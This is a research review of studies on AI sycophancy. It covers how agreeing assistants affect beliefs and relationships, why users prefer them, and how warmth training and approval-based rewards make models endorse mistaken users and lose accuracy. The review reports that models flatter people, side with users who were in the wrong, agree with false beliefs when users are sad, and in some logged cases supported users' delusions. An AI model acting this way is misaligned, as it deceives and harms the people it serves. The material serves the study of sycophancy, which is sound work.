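Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of these methods, not the reason they worked, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

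A developer who concludes from *Just the Facts* that an assistant should simply add facts could therefore end up with more errors. Conversations in the Concise condition contained about a third fewer claims than the baseline, but belief fell at least as far, which suggests that making fewer claims is a better approach. Two correct sentences about why fever follows a vaccine probably serve the parent better than ten that include a mistake.

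An assistant can cut only so much, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, with replies averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, so it evidently had not won by being more pleasant to talk to. In the Concise condition, the AI still wrote almost 200 words per reply, so it kept much of the advantage of length.

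*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at flattery and softened disagreement. Most of its 616 British participants spent about ten minutes talking aloud to GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers either told the model to keep to one side or assigned it no side. Participants' opinions moved toward the assigned side, and they moved in a pro-feminist direction even when the model had no assigned side.

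An LLM judge found social sycophancy in nearly all the conversations. It affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. Because so few conversations were free of sycophancy, the study could have missed a modest effect on opinions. Still, experiments on receptive wording between people found the same difference between what people enjoyed and what changed their minds.

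### Less hostility without a change of mind

An assistant might do some good even if the user's opinion stays the same, for example by making them less hostile to people who disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the opposing one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them.

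The researchers measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer toward the other side. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them cooler toward their own side. Their opinions on the issue did not change, and almost all the effects were gone a month later.

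The larger benefit came from agreement, which an honest assistant cannot offer when the user is wrong. The chatbot instructed to disagree civilly was the closest match to validating disagreement. It also narrowed the gap, by 3.0 points, but the effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Some participants may have warmed to the civil chatbot because they didn't notice that it disagreed with them.

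Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied the style of argument in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They cite earlier evidence that an AI that practices active listening can reduce polarization. In their experiment, 527 Americans argued about issues such as postal voting, most of them with an AI that either debated them or discussed the issue more collaboratively. Some participants defended their own opinion and others had to argue the opposite.

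For people defending their own opinion, the style made no significant difference. Their feelings toward the two sides moved closer together by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion. The collaborative style helped people arguing against their own opinion, perhaps because that task is already awkward and an opponent who attacks every point makes it harder. A user who has just made a mistaken claim is almost always defending their own view, so the first result is the relevant one for an assistant.

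### Staying in the conversation

These results all come from experiments that most participants finished. The participants in the *Just the Facts* experiments had signed up for a paid survey without knowing it was about conspiracy theories, so they had not volunteered to be corrected. But they had a financial reason to finish the survey, and the parent has no such reason to continue a conversation.

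Even so, being contradicted seems to have led some people to quit. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1 percent left during or after the full conversation, compared with 0.8 percent of those who received a single message. After the Trump shooting, roughly 8 percent of people assigned to argue with the AI dropped out, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those assigned to talk about pets. The gap was much smaller in the Kirk experiment.

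Less warmth did not increase dropout. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, 2.3 percent of people dropped out of the Just-the-Facts condition and 3.5 percent out of the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the best available evidence on whether warmth keeps people talking, and it suggests that paid participants will tolerate a neutral tone for a few minutes. In the British political experiments, participants had to complete only two exchanges to earn their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people would put up with such demanding conversations outside a survey.

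None of the experiments included a rude AI either. Rand told Nieman Lab that one would probably work less well, but this was a guess. The Just-the-Facts condition, which was plain but not blunt, suggests that a plain correction can change minds about as well as a kind one among people who read it. But warmth could matter a great deal for how many parents keep reading, since a parent who closes the app at "That is a myth" never reaches the explanation of fever.

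## What users prefer and what an agreeing assistant does to them

People usually like an assistant that agrees with them better than one that challenges them, and they are more willing to use it again. After discussing a quarrel with an agreeing assistant, they are surer that they were right, and less willing to apologize, than people whose assistant took the other side. The effect on judgement seems smaller when researchers compare an agreeing assistant with a neutral one. Few experiments vary warmth separately from agreement, so nobody yet knows whether people would like a warm correction as much as warm agreement, although there are some encouraging signs.

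### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. They counted how often replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side. On general requests for advice, Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the person's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the actions in a third set, which included lying and forging a signature.

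The headline result, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans," is a difference of 49 percentage points. The Decoder describes the gaps between models and people this way, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports the result as 49 percent more likely. The chart in the paper labels each model with its distance from the human rate, and Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49 combines the general requests with the Reddit posts. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. On general requests, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did (roughly 87 percent against 39), so "49 percent more" understates the difference.

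The Reddit result is about which side the models took, not how they phrased it. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues explained in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the models could answer these posts only with a verdict, which left no room for sympathy. But every poster was in the wrong, so the test cannot show whether the models would distinguish them from people who had behaved well. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old by now, since the researchers tested them between March and August 2025.

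### After a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes that Reddit users had blamed on the poster, and read a reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behavior as justified or unjustified. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales between people who got agreement and people who got disapproval.

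| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they could rely on their own memories. But a one-point difference after eight exchanges is still substantial. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of people whose assistant had expressed disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose assistant had agreed with them.

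Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeing replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13 percent more willing to use the agreeing model again. They also trusted the model more. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants thought better of the advice, but agreement affected their judgement just as much as it did for those who believed the reply came from an AI.

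People also didn't seem to notice that the agreeing model was taking their side. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that 7 percent of people who talked to it spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 percent who said so of the disapproving model. The agreeing model considered how things looked to the other person in the conflict in fewer than 10 percent of its messages. An assistant can do this and still be sympathetic, for example by telling someone who is angry at their sister that the anger is understandable and then asking what the sister thought was happening.

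These experiments have no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether agreement made people surer of themselves, disapproval made them less sure, or both. In the live chat, the disapproving model had to find fault with whatever the person had done, so it may have pushed some people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The parent of the feverish girl could easily read approval into a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the overload theory.

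### Three weeks with a neutral or agreeing assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeing assistant blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that the disapproving model may have produced a good part of the effect they found.

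Damage might also build up slowly, so Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters in 12 sessions over three weeks, with an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or with no AI. The topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, were ones where bad advice could do harm.

The clearest changes were in how participants related to other people. Those with the agreeing assistant became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among those with the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). The researchers suggest that friends seem less understanding when an assistant understands at once. Their analysis fits this explanation, since the drop in satisfaction went with a narrowing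 gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other people. But they did not vary that gap directly, so it may not be the cause.

These effects are small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, and many other outcomes showed no effect. People with the agreeing assistant spent as much time with others as before. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, they were no less intellectually humble, no more certain of their views, and no better or worse off emotionally. Three weeks is a short time compared with how long some people have used these products, and the effects could grow or level off over a year.

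### Which assistant people choose

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants without labels and choose which one to continue with. People chose the agreeing assistant 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

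Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar split in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on AI and society, reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or an ordinary model with no special instructions. They liked the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But people who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies.

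Hall and Hart treat the longer replies as a sign of deeper thinking. They may be right, but people also have more to explain when their opinions are challenged, and people who feel they have learned something may not have. The study's result for the ordinary model matters more to developers. That model had about the same effects as the affirming chatbot, so users who want agreement may already be getting about as much as they like.

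The experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) point to the same conclusion. In them, 1,500 people made decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary AI model, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

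The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it reliably flattered people. Yet among people who started out leaning in different directions, those who talked to it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, the conversations also made people slightly more accurate. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected such a model to push people further in the direction they already favored.

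Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the model also supplying enough useful information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version reduced this benefit but did not make people more extreme than those who had no AI. This fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which information accounted for most of the effect. It also shows that an assistant can be agreeable and still tell people something they had missed.

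However, most of these decisions involved little pride. A person choosing investments in an experiment has less reason to want agreement than someone who has just fallen out with a sister. And a reply that gives the parent three reasons to blame the vaccine and one reason not to would be a poor correction, even if it left them slightly better informed.

### What happened outside the laboratory

The best-known case of a deployed assistant flattering its users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later wrote that before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and early users liked it. Many users complained after the release.

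The episode shows how a first impression can mislead. A compliment is pleasant in a single trial, and people may need many conversations to discover that the assistant praises everything. But participants in the three-week experiment did not tire of the agreeing assistant, and felt that it understood them increasingly well. Their assistant may have been less sycophantic than the 2025 update.

In *Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. Some of the chatbots claimed to be sentient, declared romantic feelings or flattered users in ways that supported their delusions.

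Logs like these show in detail what a chatbot wrote to someone who was becoming unwell, a situation researchers could not ethically create in an experiment. But they cannot establish that the chatbot's agreement caused the illness, because a person with a growing delusion may press a chatbot until it agrees, or give up on chatbots that don't. The logs also leave out other possible causes, such as lost sleep, drug use or an earlier illness.

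The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without logs from people who weren't harmed. Frantzi and colleagues found social sycophancy in nearly all of their conversations about feminism, and those participants were ordinary volunteers. The sample of nineteen people, who came forward because they had suffered, also can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Because the chatbots offered both sympathy and endorsement, the effects of the two can't be separated in these logs. An assistant that had said "That sounds terrifying, but nobody is following you" might have helped, or the user might have taken in only the sympathy.

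Lee cites a Georgia Tech test of chatbots with simulated users who had delusions, in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with the delusions by 73.8 percent. It is unclear whether the other replies would calm a real person.

### Agreement, warmth or both

The preferences described so far don't show exactly what people are rewarding. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants the same instructions about tone, which should have isolated the effect of agreement. But they also stripped validating language from the neutral assistant's replies in a second step. This probably removed some acknowledgement along with the endorsement, making the neutral assistant less warm as well as less agreeable. People said they chose the agreeing assistant because it understood them, but an assistant can also show understanding while correcting someone.

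The first imagined-dispute experiment comes closer to the four replies to the parent, because it varied agreement and tone separately. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendlier tone had no detectable effect on people's ratings of the reply's quality or their willingness to use the model again, but agreement increased both. If warmth and agreement each add to users' approval, these results suggest that agreement adds more.

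The one exception was moral trust, the belief that the AI was honest and well-meaning. Agreeing with users raised this trust less when the tone was friendly. Validating disagreement depends on this pattern, because it means that a warm assistant loses less approval when it contradicts the user. The earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern for people's willingness to return, but in the published version only the result for moral trust survived a correction for testing several outcomes, and only barely. The friendly tone was also rather superficial, relying on phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you," which do not show that the assistant has understood the user's reasons.

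Conlon and Schwardmann describe a result consistent with this one from Sun and Wang, who had people discuss self-driving cars with an AI and found that agreement increased trust when it came without flattery. Perhaps agreement reassures people mainly when the assistant gives them no other sign of goodwill.

Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of a chatbot's validation from those of the facts it presents. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes their three experiments, in which Americans discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion. One-sided facts accounted for the chatbots' effect on how extreme people's opinions became, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. An assistant could therefore correct people pleasantly by keeping the validation and changing the facts. However, the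 validation seems to have included endorsing people's opinions. People also tended to see agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as biased, so an honest assistant may seem biased when it disagrees, even if it is kind.

Warmth can also make people trust an assistant that is wrong. In experiments by Liao and Sundar, a more conversational chatbot made people less skeptical of machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

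*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people might accept warmth without agreement. In the study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges then scored the replies for soothing, for offering a different perspective, and for endorsing the person's view of events or of other people.

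Soothing and endorsement were almost unrelated, so a reply could be high in one and low in the other. Both roles made the model more soothing. But the friend endorsed more than the ordinary model and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist endorsed less and offered more. When 94 members of the public compared the replies, they rated the friend's and the therapist's about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so agreeing less apparently lowered the therapist's rating little, if at all.

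One reason may be that people did not notice. Two clinically trained annotators both identified the same 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the raters for each reply caught only 18 of them. The annotators often disagreed about endorsement, so it is hard to spot even with training. The difference between the two roles was also modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. And a reply that does not endorse someone's view is still very different from one that says the view is false.

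The raters were also judging replies to strangers. People can easily approve of a therapist who gently suggests that someone else has misread a situation, but the person who wrote the post might have preferred the friend.

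## Experiments that train models to be warmer

Training a model to please people can also train it to agree with them, even if nobody rewards agreement directly. In one large experiment, five models trained to write warmer replies made more factual mistakes, especially when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. But in a later experiment, small models lost about as much accuracy after training on similar conversations with no added warmth, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from warmth. In another, rewarding a model for its users' emotional reactions made it quicker to endorse people who were in the wrong, but only when some of those users privately wanted validation. So a model might be able to learn to be warm without becoming deferential, although none of these experiments trained a model to correct false beliefs kindly and then tested both its corrections and its kindness.

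### How approval can train agreement

In reinforcement learning from ratings, the scores often come from a reward model, which predicts how much raters will like a reply. Developers also limit how far training moves the assistant from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this process. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1 and one reply scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7.

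Whether agreement becomes more common depends on its covariance with reward, which is positive when agreeing replies tend to score higher than the others. For small values of β,

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward)

The covariance is calculated over the replies the model would have written before training. For larger values of β, the exact formula replaces the reward with exp(β*r*) and divides the covariance by the average of exp(β*r*).

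The covariance can be positive even if raters do not care about agreement. Suppose that, before training, an assistant's warm replies to the frightened parent usually agree with the overload theory and its cold ones usually don't. Raters give one point for warmth and nothing for anything else, and β is 1.

| Reply | Share before | Reward | exp(β*r*) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | 40% | 1 | 2.72 | 58% |
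| Validating disagreement | 10% | 1 | 2.72 | 15% |
| Blunt correction | 40% | 0 | 1 | 22% |
| Cold agreement | 10% | 0 | 1 | 5% |

Agreement rises 14 points, from 50 to 64 percent, close to the 15 points that the approximation predicts from the covariance of 0.15. Disagreement that validates the user also becomes more common, but warm agreement gains far more because the model was already writing it four times as often. If warm and cold replies had each been evenly split between agreeing and correcting, the covariance would have been zero and agreement would have stayed at 50 percent.

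Training also has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a mistake. If the model agreed with the parent 1 percent of the time, even a full point of reward for agreement would raise that to less than 3 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. Training on ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

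The researchers also derive the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false claims from rising. In the example above, taking about 0.57 points from each agreeing reply would hold agreement at 50 percent and raise validating disagreement from 10 to 20 percent. A designer would want this outcome, but the researchers derived it mathematically and did not train a model with the penalty. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they concede that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement. If a detector mistook "it is natural to suspect the last thing that happened to her" for agreement, the penalty would discourage the validating disagreement it was meant to protect.

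### Five models learn to sound like a friend

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when a model learns warmth from examples. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 donated ChatGPT conversations. They told it to keep the facts but write more warmly, like the user's closest and most supportive friend. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o itself and four open models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters on the new replies.

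The researchers tested the models before and after the warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the test. On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

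| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, higher than most of these averages. The largest increases presumably come from particular models and kinds of message.

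Most of the extra errors that warm models made when users stated false beliefs came from a general loss of accuracy, rather than deference. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no opinion, and a false belief added only about 4 more. Those 4 points are substantive deference, because the user's opinion changed the answer. The general loss of accuracy would also hurt users who had no false belief.

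The result for sadness is worrying for people who turn to an assistant when they are upset. In the researchers' illustration, a sad user says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. But anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap between the two models, and the researchers did not test fear, so the result may not apply to the parent of the feverish girl.

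Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors, but it was still 7.0 points.

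In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the five models on cold versions of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79 percent of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did little harm by itself, at least to those three models.

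However, the warm models had learned to sound like a close friend, not to validate users while disagreeing with them. Playing a close friend also led GPT-5.6 to endorse more in the experiment by Chi and colleagues. The training conversations covered factual, creative, technical and other requests, and the researchers did not select for mistaken users. The thousands of warm replies used in training may therefore have included very few warm corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on honest disagreement from skilled therapists, but consider it an open question whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

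### The same conversations without the warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the kind of conversation used for training may contribute more to these declines than its tone does. Long, casual chats are unlike short factual questions, so a model trained on them may get worse at answering such questions, whatever the tone of the replies. To test this, they assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two versions of each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both teams used.

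| Model | Replies | General knowledge | Common misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama | Warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen | Original | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen | Warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | Original | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek | Warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. If warmth had caused most of the drop, accuracy should have fallen clearly more with the warm replies.

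This seems to contradict the cold control, but the two teams used their controls on different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of GPT-4o and two open models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used only small models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any further training, and larger ones mainly after warm training. Shi and colleagues also used about five times as many training conversations (counting repeats) and twice the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. This heavier training could have caused much of the accuracy loss in every version of their models.

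Their tests may also be less sensitive to warmth. They used multiple-choice questions for medicine and common misconceptions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, as an assistant would. A model that softens an error in conversation may still pick the right option from a list.

Neither control isolates warmth perfectly. The cold replies were unusually terse as well as unsympathetic, and the terseness may have improved accuracy and made warmth look more harmful than it is. The original replies were older ChatGPT text that had not been rewritten, so rewriting could have improved the warm replies in other ways and hidden some of the harm. The experiment still needed would train the larger models on plain replies too and let them answer freely. On current evidence, warmth probably does some harm to larger models, but the 7.4-point average is an uncertain estimate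 of how much.

Shi and colleagues then tried matching the tone to the task. They collected 4,803 prompts that resembled their tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once warmly and once in a tone that was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. General accuracy held up better than it had after training on the ChatGPT conversations.

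This experiment gives some evidence against uniform warmth. One test measures honesty by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. Training on warm replies lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on the matched tones lowered two of the scores by 8 and 6 points and raised the other by 20. GPT-4o wrote the replies to the same prompts in both versions, so the difference must have come from how it wrote them. But a firm reply to a mistaken user probably has different content from a warm one, and the experiment had no plain version for comparison.

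Training with matched tones reduced sycophancy only a little. In the test, the model read a description of a user who held some opinion, then chose an answer to a question on politics, philosophy or research. Llama chose an answer other than the user's 3.7 percent of the time before training and 9.6 percent after training with matched tones. Training with uniform warmth left the figure at 3.7 percent. The improvement from matched tones is large in relative terms, but the model still sided with the user more than 90 percent of the time. On a question with two options, a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with them about half the time. Because Llama disagreed so rarely before training, the test also could not have shown much of an increase in sycophancy from warmth.

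The matched tones also don't address how to validate a user while disagreeing. The dataset a prompt came from determines the tone of the reply, so corrections are firm and emotional support is warm, but the parent needs both in one reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real messages mix these needs and suggest choosing a tone for each message.

They also added emotional sentences to factual questions, and the results only partly match those for sadness. Honesty under pressure improved in all six model versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The untrained Llama fell from 43 to 29 percent correct on medical reasoning, and it sometimes suggested crisis services instead of answering.

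### Lowering the bar for everyone

A model can also learn warmth from how people react to it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in conversations with users simulated by another language model. At the end of each conversation, the simulator scored the user's emotional state, and this score was the reward. The simulated users came from RLVER, a published training system in which 24.6 percent of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model being trained could not see these goals. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50 percent and kept everything else the same.

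They then gave each model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that half the posters were at fault. LLM judges counted a reply as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming any fault. In a check with human annotators, warm replies that named a fault rarely counted as endorsements, so the measure captures endorsement rather than kindness.

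The original model endorsed 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. After training with no validation-seekers, it endorsed 34 to 36 percent. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the figure by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other.

Signal-detection theory can show whether the model had become a worse judge or just readier to endorse anyone. Let *H* be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and *F* the share of at-fault posters. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Discrimination, written *d′*, and the criterion, written *c*, are then

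*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d′* means the model discriminates better, and a lower *c* means it endorses more readily. For the original model, *H* is 0.61 and *F* is 0.34. The corresponding *z* values are 0.28 and −0.41, so *d′* is about 0.69 and *c* is about 0.07. The model does better than chance, which would give a *d′* of 0, but its discrimination in these disputes is mediocre.

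Across the trained models, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50 percent lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d′* by 0.12. The table applies those changes to the original model. Its last row shows a hypothetical model that has become stricter but no better at judging.

| Model | Not-at-fault posters endorsed (*H*) | At-fault posters endorsed (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
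| Trained with 50% validation-seekers (estimated) | 79% | 49% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Stricter, invented | 40% | 17% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Training with validation-seekers made the model more willing to clear everyone, but no worse at telling the groups apart. This helped people who had done nothing wrong and misled people who had done something wrong. If *F* had risen to 49 percent while *H* stayed at 61 percent, *d′* would have dropped to about 0.3, meaning the model had become worse at telling the groups apart. The invented model clears half as many guilty posters as the original, but it also fails to clear most of the innocent ones.

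Asking for honesty did little to prevent the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Some versions of the posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly." In the models trained with 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points when the post included such a request and 13 points when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The request had barely affected the original model either. A user who suspects an assistant of flattery can't rely on asking it to be honest.

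The covariance formula predicts this. If the model can't distinguish users who want validation from those who don't, it learns from the average reaction, and endorsement earns more reward on average once enough users reward it. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the users' goals during training, the model endorsed at least 96 percent of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault users less often than before. But its endorsements matched who deserved them no better than the original model's did.

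The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the emotion reward with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that was given neither the user's goal nor instructions about agreement. Validation-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, by 13 points compared with 17 under the emotion reward. The rated conversations included users' reactions, though, so the ratings may have indirectly reflected their preferences.

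When validation-seekers were left out of training, rewarding a model for improving people's feelings did not make it endorse more wrongdoing. This is the most encouraging result for acknowledging users while disagreeing with them. In a smaller repeat with a Llama model, however, one of the versions trained without validation-seekers did endorse somewhat more wrongdoing. Scores on a general test of emotional intelligence showed no clear pattern across the trained Qwen models, so it is unclear whether any of them became more empathetic.

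Shi and colleagues did find a gain in empathy when they rewarded a similar Qwen model for empathetic replies, as scored by another language model. Its average empathy score on counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. However, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35 to 29 percent, and its honesty under pressure from 26 to 20 percent. This was a single training run, and the reward measured accuracy by the scoring model's ratings rather than against reference answers.

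Publicly released models give weaker support. Zhang and colleagues compared six usable models trained for empathy with the models they were built from, and five endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than their originals did. Kardia-R1's endorsement rate was 64 percent, compared with 30 percent for its original. But only one of the two models in which the researchers had predicted a rise clearly showed it. The released models also differ from their originals in many ways besides the users they trained with.

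The team suggests adding simulated users who reward being challenged, but did not test this. They did try penalizing undeserved endorsement. The results varied between training runs, and some runs ended with more endorsement than before. The team did not use the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, but these results suggest that such a formula may be difficult to apply.

### When fixing one bias creates another

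Penalties can also have side effects that are easy to miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for long replies. The average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80 to 84 percent, and its accuracy on open-ended general knowledge questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty had caused neither side effect.

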